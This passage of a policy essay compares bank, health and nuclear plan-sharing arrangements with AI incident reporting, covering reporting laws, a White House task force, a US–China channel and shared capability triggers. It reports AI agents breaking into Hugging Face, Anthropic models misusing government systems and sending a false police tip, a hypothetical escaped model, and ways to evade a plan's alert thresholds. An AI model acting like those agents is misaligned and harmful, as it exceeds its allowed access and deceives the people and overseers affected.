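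The pilot has produced a starting set of scenarios and RAND has a format for the exercises, so the main things missing are a body to receive the plans and organisations willing to send them. A company could volunteer before any law required it to, especially if it already depended on the other two in an emergency, but it would still want to know who else could read its plan.

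## How nuclear safety, public health and banking exchange plans

Large banks already file plans for their own failure, under rules about who may read them. Countries have also agreed by treaty to warn one another about epidemics and nuclear accidents. Mengesha takes the health and nuclear arrangements as models for the registry. The paper does not discuss bank plans, although they are a closer match. The arrangements differ in how much anyone can learn before an emergency:

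| Arrangement | What others see in advance | Who sees it | Can they see how the author would decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank resolution plans | How a failed bank could be wound down | Regulators; the public sees a summary | Partly, but regulators make many of the decisions |
| Crisis groups for global banks | The home regulator's plan for taking over the bank | Regulators in the bank's other main countries | Largely |
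| International Health Regulations | A common test for when to report an outbreak | Nearly every country | Only the decision to report |
| Nuclear notification convention | Contact points and a list of what to report | Countries that have joined | No |
| International Nuclear Event Scale | Definitions of severity levels | Everyone | No |
| US nuclear plant emergency plans | Triggers and the actions that follow | The national regulator, state and local authorities | Largely |

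Organisations share response plans under banking arrangements and the US rules for nuclear plants. The health regulations and the nuclear convention mainly require notification, and the event scale provides terms for describing events.

### Bank resolution plans

A resolution plan, or living will, describes how a large bank could fail without bringing down other banks or leaving taxpayers with the losses. The US Congress began requiring these plans in 2010, after a financial crisis in which governments rescued several banks because they saw no safe way to close them.

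The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits in US banks and takes over banks that fail. Its chairman, Travis Hill (2025), describes two sets of plans in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*. The parent companies of large banks send the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, a plan for taking the whole group through bankruptcy. Large banks also send the FDIC a plan with the practical information it would need to sell or run the bank. The Federal Reserve (2025) publishes a section of each parent company's plan that summarises parts of it, and keeps the rest confidential.

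Each bank shows its plan to the regulators, who can compare it with other banks' plans. Banks do not exchange plans with one another, and the regulators do not share their own plan in return.

The regulators can reject a plan, whereas Mengesha's registry could only have suggested changes. *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that the regulators look for deficiencies, which could make a plan unworkable, and for less serious shortcomings. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. Wells Fargo's revised plan also failed, and that December the regulators barred the bank from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank companies until it fixed the remaining problems.

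Expert reviewers can still disagree about the same plan. In 2024 the FDIC judged a weakness in Citigroup's plan to be a deficiency, while the Federal Reserve considered it a shortcoming, which is a less serious finding.

In May the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the regulators had found neither kind of weakness in the latest plans from the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones. In every earlier round, at least some of the largest banks had received a shortcoming, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*. The change may be due to better plans or more lenient regulators. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026), FDIC board member Jonathan Gould abstained from the vote to release the findings because he saw problems with the planning process. None of the eight largest US banks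 has failed since the rules took effect, so nobody knows how well an approved plan would work.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Three large US banks failed in the spring of 2023: Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) examined how well the agency had prepared. The FDIC's illustrative timeline for such a failure gave staff 90 days for final preparations, but they had one day for Silicon Valley Bank, two for Signature and four for First Republic.

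Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan in December 2022. The FDIC needs about four months to review a plan, so the FDIC had not finished when the bank failed on 10 March. The plan did not list potential buyers or explain how the bank would communicate in a crisis. Signature had not filed a plan, because its first was due in June.

The FDIC partly caused these gaps. In November 2018 it suspended the filing requirement while it considered changes, and it did not restore the requirement for the largest banks until January 2021. The inspectors estimate that without the suspension, Silicon Valley Bank would have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021. The failures are therefore poor evidence about what a mature, reviewed plan can do, but better evidence that a filing regime can miss the banks that fail next.

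Silicon Valley Bank's plan also arrived too late for the staff who needed it. One FDIC division reviewed the largest banks' plans, while another supplied many of the staff who would handle a failed bank. The second division got access to the plan on 9 March, the day before the bank failed. Its staff were also generally unfamiliar with the first division's new procedures for large regional banks, and fell back on those they used for other banks.

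The FDIC's own plans left unclear who would make decisions. Its framework gave a key role to an "Executive Lead", but neither the framework nor the relevant guide specified who would appoint this person or how staff would learn of the appointment. During the bank failures, some staff did not know who held the role or what that person could decide. The procedures also contained 35 unresolved problems that staff had marked as high priority.

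Some preparation did help. The two divisions had worked together on legal templates for bridge banks, which are temporary banks that the FDIC runs after a failure, so they could set up two within days. But Hill considers bridge banks a costly outcome, because customers kept withdrawing money from both and the banks lost value. He would rather sell a failed bank over a weekend. The FDIC's rules had pushed banks to base their plans on a bridge bank, so a bank could have written an excellent plan for a strategy the regulator would later try to avoid.

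### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse failed nine days after Silicon Valley Bank, and its regulators were much better prepared. International standards call for each of the world's most important banks to have a crisis management group, in which the home regulator and its main foreign counterparts plan together for the bank's possible failure. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the Swiss regulator, FINMA, began intensive meetings of Credit Suisse's group in the summer of 2022.

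The Swiss regulator FINMA planned a bail-in of Credit Suisse, which would have made the bank's investors pay for its rescue. It would have wiped out the shareholders and turned more than 50 billion francs of the bank's debt into new shares. FINMA valued the bank twice and went through English translations of its draft order with the foreign regulators. Those regulators received near-final documents on Saturday 18 March 2023, and everyone was ready to act by Sunday.

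This is the closest any of the three fields comes to note-exchange, because several authorities knew in detail what another authority planned to do, helped improve the plan, and prepared their own steps to fit it.

On Sunday the Swiss authorities instead helped a competitor, UBS, buy Credit Suisse, with an emergency decree that took away the shareholders' vote on the merger. They feared that a bail-in would unsettle markets already shaken by the American bank failures, and they doubted that it would restore confidence in Credit Suisse.

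The preparations still had some value. If the merger talks had collapsed, FINMA would have carried out the bail-in the same day. The government had already drafted a law on emergency lending to failing banks, so it could introduce the lending quickly as part of the merger. The Financial Stability Board concludes that the episode shows the international framework is sound, but the Board developed that framework, and the review does not establish whether the bail-in would have worked.

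FINMA had told the crisis management group that a merger was an alternative, but investors had only the public framework to go by. In interviews with the Board, representatives of 13 large global investors said the market had mostly expected a bail-in, which would have left shareholders with nothing. Under the merger, shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of the bank's riskiest bonds lost about 16 billion. Regulators in Britain, Hong Kong and the European Union had to reassure investors in similar bonds elsewhere. A plan that lists only the preferred action can therefore mislead readers who use it to predict the author's decisions, even if the author is honest. Those readers also need to know the other options and what would make the author switch.

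The US Securities and Exchange Commission was not invited to join the group until November 2022, and it then took some time to join because its commissioners first had to approve the terms. Its staff thought that a bail-in would face legal challenges under US securities law, and FINMA acknowledged that some legal problems would have remained even after months of work. The Board recommends also contacting regulators outside the group, especially where markets open first on Monday morning.

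### From written plans to tested abilities

US regulators have since become less enthusiastic about long written plans. Hill says, for example, that a list of key employees filed last year is much less useful than the ability to produce an accurate one on the day the bank fails. In 2025 the FDIC stopped requiring some speculative analysis of how a bank might fail, but kept its emphasis on whether a bank can quickly set up a data room, an online collection of documents for potential buyers.

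In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting more than half of the required content of banks' resolution plans and focusing on operational information, as Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains. The proposal would also raise the size at which a bank must file a plan, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026), so another regional bank could fail with no plan on file, as Signature did. Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026) describes the further idea of reducing deposit-insurance fees for larger banks that can show they are able to fill a data room quickly or give the FDIC early access to their systems.

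Mengesha would reward organisations for the quality of their filed plans, whereas Hill's version rewards a demonstrated ability, which is harder to fake. Mengesha's emphasis on the decision process probably still suits AI, even though the FDIC's reforms are cutting the discussion of strategy and keeping the practical details. The FDIC takes control of a failed bank and chooses the strategy itself, so it has little need to know how the bank's managers would have chosen. An AI developer would probably keep control of its models during a crisis, so a cloud company or government would still need to know how the developer would decide.

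### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are a treaty that sets out when countries must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a health emergency. The current version dates from 2005 and took effect in 2007. It includes a decision instrument, a short flowchart that officials work through when they detect an unusual event. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always requires a report. For other events, officials answer four questions:

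- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. WHO can also ask a country about rumours or news reports, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours.

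The questions are a decision process, published in advance and the same for everyone. They also work when nobody has identified the cause, which makes them a better model for AI than a list of named hazards. But they cover only the decision to report. Each government decides what it would do about its borders, schools or hospitals. If it blocks travellers or goods in ways that significantly disrupt international traffic, it must explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours of starting, by which time its neighbours have already felt the effects.

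COVID-19 exposed delays in both parts of this arrangement. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice that Wuhan's health commission had posted online. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. WHO declared an international emergency, then its highest alert, on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at a meeting on 22 January.

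The eight days may have mattered, but the panel criticized what came next at least as strongly. Many countries waited to see how the disease would develop, and the panel described February 2020 as a lost month. Others restricted travel against WHO's advice. Every government learned from the alert that the situation was serious, but the alert didn't commit any of them to a particular response, and none could look up what the others would do.

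Countries had also scored their own preparedness in advance, and many had invited outside experts to check it. These scores did not predict which countries would cope well. The panel said this was because the scores gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt quickly. The registry could make the same mistake if it scored organisations on their staff and equipment but not on how their leaders would make decisions.

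Mengesha accepts that countries have been slow to build the capacities the regulations require, and treats this as a reason to start early with AI. That is fair, but the regulations had been in force for more than twelve years when COVID-19 appeared, so an early start was not enough.

Amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and a new committee of member countries will support implementation. The United States rejected the amendments. Countries that accepted them still choose their own responses, so they would not learn one another's plans from a pandemic emergency alert.

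### The nuclear convention and event scale

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. It acknowledged the accident on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion. Wilkinson and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of how a disaster can make countries accept rules that experts had long thought necessary.

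A country must notify others if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. It can do this directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later updates should cover the likely cause, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures "taken or planned". Each country also names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

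The convention comes closest to sharing a response in the phrase "taken or planned", but other countries receive this information after the accident has begun. The country must notify "forthwith", with no deadline in hours, and its own officials first judge whether the release could matter abroad.

The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to explain the severity of events to the public. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Mengesha values the scale because it lets different organisations interpret an event quickly without renegotiating definitions during a crisis.

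The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 gives reason to doubt this. Japanese officials first rated it at level 4 on 12 March, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. The early ratings were for individual reactors, while the final one covered the whole site. Level 7 is the highest on the scale, so Fukushima received the same rating as Chernobyl, although Japan estimated at the time that its release was about a tenth as large. The definitions had not changed, but officials needed reliable measurements to apply them, and those came late. That September, the IAEA's members adopted an action plan that included a review of how well the scale works for communication.

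Governments also reacted differently to the same accident. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant and told those between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens within 80 kilometres of the plant to leave, which covered an area 16 times as large as Japan's evacuation zone. Both governments knew the accident was serious, but they used different assumptions and accepted different risks. Other countries could not have learned of these differences in advance from the convention or the scale.

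#### Emergency plans at US nuclear plants

The nuclear industry exchanges response plans locally. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators required each nuclear plant to prepare an emergency plan with its state and local authorities. The operators and authorities agree on emergency action levels. These are specific readings or events, such as the loss of all cooling, that place an emergency in one of four classes. The national regulator approves the levels, and the operators review them with the authorities every year.

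Each emergency class leads to set actions. In the most serious class, the operators must recommend whether people nearby should evacuate or take shelter. Operators have 15 minutes to classify an emergency and another 15 to notify the authorities, and everyone involved rehearses the plan in a full exercise every two years. A local official can therefore know in advance what will set off the alarm, who will call, and what the operators will probably recommend.

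Exchanging plans works for nuclear plants partly because a plant stays in one place and its neighbours rarely change. But an accident can disable the facilities a plan relies on. Japan's planners had put the local emergency headquarters about five kilometres from the Fukushima plant. The earthquake cut the headquarters' power and communications, and radiation forced the staff to leave within days.

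### Where the parallels with AI fail

Mengesha points out that harms from AI often have no clear boundaries. By contrast, a regulator closes a bank on a particular day, and a laboratory can identify a virus. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the event was at once a cyberattack, a failed safety test and a partial loss of control. If each category had its own threshold and its own authority, three agencies might have received a report, or each might have left it to the others. The four health questions partly avoid this problem because they concern consequences, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a serious impact when, for instance, the harm is psychological and builds up over months.

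AI developers also have far fewer incidents to learn from than bank regulators or nuclear engineers. The FDIC has dealt with failed banks since 1933, including hundreds after the 2008 crisis, and engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades, so both can set thresholds from evidence. The FDIC was still unprepared for banks that collapsed in days, because its experience came from slower failures. AI models change so quickly that last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's. The registry's first thresholds would mostly be informed guesses, so its members should expect to revise them often.

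AI incidents may also leave less time. FINMA and its partners had about eight months to prepare for the failure of Credit Suisse. The health regulations give a country up to 72 hours to report an event after detecting it. At Hugging Face, the agents found login credentials on 10 July and were widening their access by 12 July, so a report on that schedule would have arrived after most of the damage was done. The 15-minute limits at US nuclear plants are a better model. Operators can meet them because they and the authorities have already agreed on the thresholds and the actions. This is an argument for more detailed plans in AI as well as faster reporting.

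Of the differences between these fields and AI, commercial rivalry is the hardest to design around. Countries worry that reporting an outbreak will reduce their trade, and banks compete fiercely, but a bank's resolution plan applies once the bank has failed, when its managers have little left to protect. An AI developer would have to keep competing after carrying out its plan, possibly against companies that had read the plan and knew when the developer would pause. Banks have never had to risk competitors reading their full plans, because they send them to regulators, who can demand changes, and competitors see only the summaries. Banking is therefore a good precedent for giving a developer's plan to a regulator, but it offers almost no guidance on how competitors could show one another when they would hold back a model.

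## What AI developers and governments tell each other now

AI developers share a lot of safety information with competitors and authorities, but most of it concerns dangers they have found or incidents that have already happened. Their published frameworks include some of the conditions that would trigger a response. European regulators can also see parts of the developers' decision process, but competitors and infrastructure operators mostly cannot. Governments have written much less about how they would respond.

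### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main channel between competitors is the voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what the agreement should cover. Members may share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** for example, a way around a model's safeguards, or a method of planting harmful material in its training data.
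- **Threats:** who is trying to steal or manipulate models, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, such as improving tests, strengthening safeguards and repairing a company's own systems. Another is preparing for incidents, which allows a company to use a competitor's warning to improve its response plan "by identifying threat-specific procedures and countermeasures in advance". However, the three categories do not cover sharing that plan with anyone.

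If a model's biology test results were ambiguous, for example, its developer could tell the other members about the capability and the tests it used. The categories don't cover whether the developer would hold the model back on that evidence.

The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that well-defined categories bring together the technical teams working on a particular risk, and that companies are more likely to keep taking part if what they receive is useful. This is a sensible way to exchange details of attacks, but adding response plans would be harder because the engineers who study ways around safeguards usually don't decide whether to pause training or withdraw a product. The executives who make those decisions and their lawyers would have to join too.

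According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the channel is meant to increase information-sharing about risks such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and reports concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies. But its May 2026 brief doesn't give the number of exchanges or an example of a weakness that a member fixed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agreement has achieved. The Forum wants to add other developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments. For now, non-members such as Hugging Face would get no warning through this channel.

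### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes close to requiring a response plan. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law does not specify how much detail they must give, so a company could leave out its standard of evidence or its deadlines. Large developers must also, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

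The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further into the decision process. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write down:

- the criteria by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the reasons for them;
- the safeguards it will need at each level of risk;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risk;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to continue with a model, and by what process.

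The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to give the European AI Office a framework that covers several fields of a response plan. The office can then compare how different developers would decide, much as bank regulators compare living wills. Developers do not receive one another's frameworks, and the code does not require the office to send them a plan of its own.

All three regimes also require reports after an incident:

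| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
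| EU code of practice | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but it offers a way to comply with the binding AI Act, which the European Commission has had power to enforce since 2 August 2026 |

The state laws may face federal opposition, since a December 2025 presidential order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Meta declined to sign the European code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Companies outside the code must still comply with the AI Act by other means.

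An incident report under the European code should state what the company has done or intends to do in response, and anything it recommends that the authorities do. Like the nuclear convention's requirement to report measures "taken or planned", this gives the authorities part of a response plan, but only once the incident has begun.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how late a required report could be. OpenAI connected its own tests to the attack on 20 July 2026. If each rule had applied and the clock had started that day, a report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in Europe and 4 August in California. OpenAI told Hugging Face before any of these deadlines. But Hugging Face most needed the information in the days before 20 July, when no deadline was running because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

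California's rule might not have covered the intrusion. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An intrusion that injured nobody would qualify only if it met another part of the definition. A company could comply with the law and still not report an event that other companies urgently needed to know about.

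#### The White House's reporting demand

The federal government added its own demand on 9 October 2026, when the leaders of a new White House task force on AI told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had misused government websites and other systems. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general). In their statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the leaders called these steps "not optional", but did not name a penalty or explain how they would enforce them.

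The word "immediately" also leaves open when the duty begins. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. As Hoefer recounts, the company detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so even a strict notification rule would have saved only days, while better monitoring could have saved about two months.

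Companies may also hesitate to be frank. Hoefer notes that engineers elsewhere can learn from a candid report what failed, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also learn what the company knew and when. The government may be trying to reduce this risk. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If agencies agree, the protection should ideally cover plans as well. A company runs a similar legal risk if it discloses in advance that its shutdown takes three hours, and this information would help other companies more before an incident than after one.

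### Testing agreements

Government testers can learn about a dangerous capability before the public does. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI standards centre access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models from several leading developers, and all these arrangements are voluntary.

OpenAI gave an example of this in September 2025. Testers at the US centre had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. They could take over the agent about half the time by combining the two. They told OpenAI, which fixed both within one business day.

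In this case neither side needed to know the other's plan, because the right response was obvious and OpenAI could carry it out alone. Suppose the testers had instead found that a model could disable a power station's controls. The developer would want to know whether the government planned to warn the grid operators, and how long it would ask the company to wait while they prepared. The government would want to know whether the company would delay the release. Both sides may respond to the same test result without knowing what the other will do.

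In June 2026 a presidential order extended this kind of access. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but the order did not let the government approve or block a release. An agency that found a serious danger would therefore have to either persuade the developer to wait or start helping potential victims prepare. The 30-day review window would be more useful if the agency had already worked out whom to warn, in what order, and what they could do in a month.

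### What governments say about their own responses

The closest thing to a published US government response plan is the playbook on AI and cybersecurity that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released in January 2025. It comes from a partnership with industry that, as CISA describes it, gathers and shares information about cyber risks to support joint planning, defence and response. The playbook explains what companies can voluntarily report about an attack or weakness, and what the agency and its partners may do with that information, such as checking it and warning others who could be affected.

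A company can learn from the playbook roughly how a report will move through the agency. That is part of a decision process, but the playbook does not commit the agency to act. It also does not specify how much evidence the agency needs before it warns power companies, or how many hours a warning would take.

The playbook grew partly out of the June 2024 exercise at Microsoft, which simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The incidents of 2026, however, often involved an AI doing something it was not supposed to do without anyone having attacked it.

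The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA addressed this second kind in October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the limits set by their operator. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the event is not a control incident, because the trick is the primary cause. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

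The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It asks them to prepare much of what belongs in a response plan:

| Practice in the guidance | Matching field in a response plan |
|---|---|
| Set indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses | Signal and threshold |
| Write a policy of "intended responses to defined scenarios" and build tools to enforce it automatically | Action |
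| Build ways to block or shut down agents rapidly | Resources |
| Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly | Notification |
| Check and strengthen containment before letting agents resume | End |

The guidance also recommends drills and a channel for outsiders to report being affected by someone's agents. If every developer had had such a channel in July, Hugging Face would have had somewhere to send its evidence, although it would still have had to guess which developers to ask.

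A developer that followed this advice would have most of a document worth exchanging. But the guidance places the response policy in the preparation stage and leaves contact with affected parties, the government and the public until the last stage, reporting. Mengesha's proposal would make some of that contact happen earlier. NIST, NSA and CISA also leave a common severity score for future work. Until they agree on one, developers might use "severe" for very different events, which would make their policies hard to compare.

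In May 2026 NIST, the government's standards agency, brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss AI incidents. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the coordination and responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need clarifying.

The White House task force could fill some of these gaps. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which developers can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes as the start of a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. That window closes on 12 February 2027. The reporting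 system could include a short statement of which official reads a warning, which agencies that official calls, and how soon the company can expect an answer. This would take the government little effort and would make the system an exchange instead of another one-way report.

### The White House Accord

The task force also oversees the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Its four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,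 2026) also lists board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to the following dates, as Stan reports:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
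- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every December deadline by creating a team, signing a contract and publishing a schedule.

The roadmaps might reveal new triggers or safeguards if they are detailed enough. But each of these commitments concerns how a company supervises itself, and none requires it to show another company what it would do in an emergency. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, also did not sign the accord. If an escaped model were running on either company's machines, the model's developer could not learn from the accord how quickly those machines could be shut down.

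An independent board committee could still help with exchanging plans later. Another developer or a regulator is more likely to trust a plan if people who don't report to the chief executive have reviewed it. That depends on how independent the committee's members are, and on whether they may tell outsiders when management departs from the plan.

### A channel between the United States and China

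If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would first want to know whether Washington had ordered the attack. The developer might be able to show that it was an accident, but probably not quickly, and not to a foreign government with no reason to believe the developer. The officials in RAND's Los Angeles exercise faced the same problem from the American side.

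Proposals for a US–China channel on AI incidents are meant to speed up that first conversation. The best precedent is probably a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It did not require either country to reveal its war plans, but each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. Each also promised to try to act in ways the other could not misinterpret during other unexplained nuclear incidents.

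An AI version could start with equally modest promises. Each government would name an official whom the other could call at any hour, and they would agree on which events justified a call. The caller would report what had happened, whether the developer still controlled the system and what it was doing to stop it. As with the nuclear convention, most of this information would arrive after the incident began. The two governments would gain more from discussing in advance what evidence would convince each that an attack was an accident. Server records might help, but a government would hesitate to share them if they also revealed how its companies train models or how its agencies monitor them.

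American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. At a meeting that November, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting created a way to report AI incidents. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. This position does not rule out a phone line between two governments, because a phone line would not require such control.

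The administration's public work on AI incidents in autumn 2026 was mostly domestic. Stan notes that at its October meeting, the task force commissioned a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Contact with foreign governments was not among them, although an incident in any of the three could affect other countries.

### The search for a shared trigger

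Proposals to slow AI development have become more specific since the summer. Neither the employees' letter of July nor Amodei's essay in September set a capability level at which companies should slow down. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

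This has the form of an if-then commitment that several companies could share. If they all used the same limit, a developer would not have to interpret five differently worded triggers to guess when its competitors might hold back. But they would all need to measure their models the same way, which is harder than it sounds.

Researchers often express pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki suggested, as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 7 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, where *L* is the model's average loss per piece of text, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4.

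Suppose two companies test equally good models on the same 1,000 characters, and each model's losses add up to 500. Company A's software divides the text into 250 pieces, so the average loss is 2 and the perplexity is 7.4. Company B's software divides it into 200 longer pieces, so the average loss is 2.5 and the perplexity is 12.2. If the limit were 10, Company A would have passed it and Company B would not, although their models predict the text equally well. The companies could avoid this by measuring loss per character, which is 0.5 for both. They would also need to agree on the test text and keep it out of the training data. (The figures are invented, but the effect of dividing text differently is real.)

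Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan offered to collaborate but raised more serious objections. Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection matters most for a shared trigger, because the danger could grow without the figures showing it.

Companies could add other measures, such as tests of long tasks or research ability, and act when a model passed any of them. This would make the limit harder to avoid but would also cause more false alarms. Companies would have to agree on how to respond to false alarms, since one that stopped training because of a faulty test would lose time to its competitors.

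Even a perfect measure would determine only when a plan is triggered. Someone would still have to make the difficult judgement of whether the safeguards were adequate, as Altman and Brockman require. If each company judged its own safeguards, a cautious developer might wait six months at a limit that a less cautious one passed in a week. Companies could rely on the limit only if they knew each other's standards of evidence or accepted a common judge.

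A common limit also affects companies at different times. The leading developer reaches it first and has to stop or prove its safeguards while its competitors can still catch up. A developer that is six months behind may support a strict limit because it expects the limit to burden the leader most. The leader has a reason to prefer a looser limit, or to insist that everyone slow down on the same date. It is disputed whether competitors may lawfully agree to a common limit or a simultaneous slowdown.

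## Information-security limits on disclosure

A response plan describes what its author will do in an emergency, which helps other organisations prepare but can also help an attacker. Some parts are too dangerous to publish, though each part withheld leaves somebody less able to prepare.

### What a plan could give away

An attacker would look in a response plan for activity that goes unnoticed. Suppose a developer's plan tells staff to investigate any account that sends more than 100 suspicious requests an hour. A criminal who had read the plan could send 90 an hour from each of 20 accounts, or 1,800 an hour in total, without triggering an alarm. Deadlines also help attackers. If staff have an hour to decide what to do after an alert, an intruder can expect to have most of that hour to copy files.

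A plan can also show an attacker how to trigger a response deliberately. In the hypothetical case of the escaped model, the cloud provider would suspend an account after a complaint from a verified company and a quick check. An attacker who had broken into a verified company's email could use that rule to get a hospital's account suspended. The contact list would help the attacker pose as a duty manager, and the resources field would show how many false alarms it takes to keep everyone busy.

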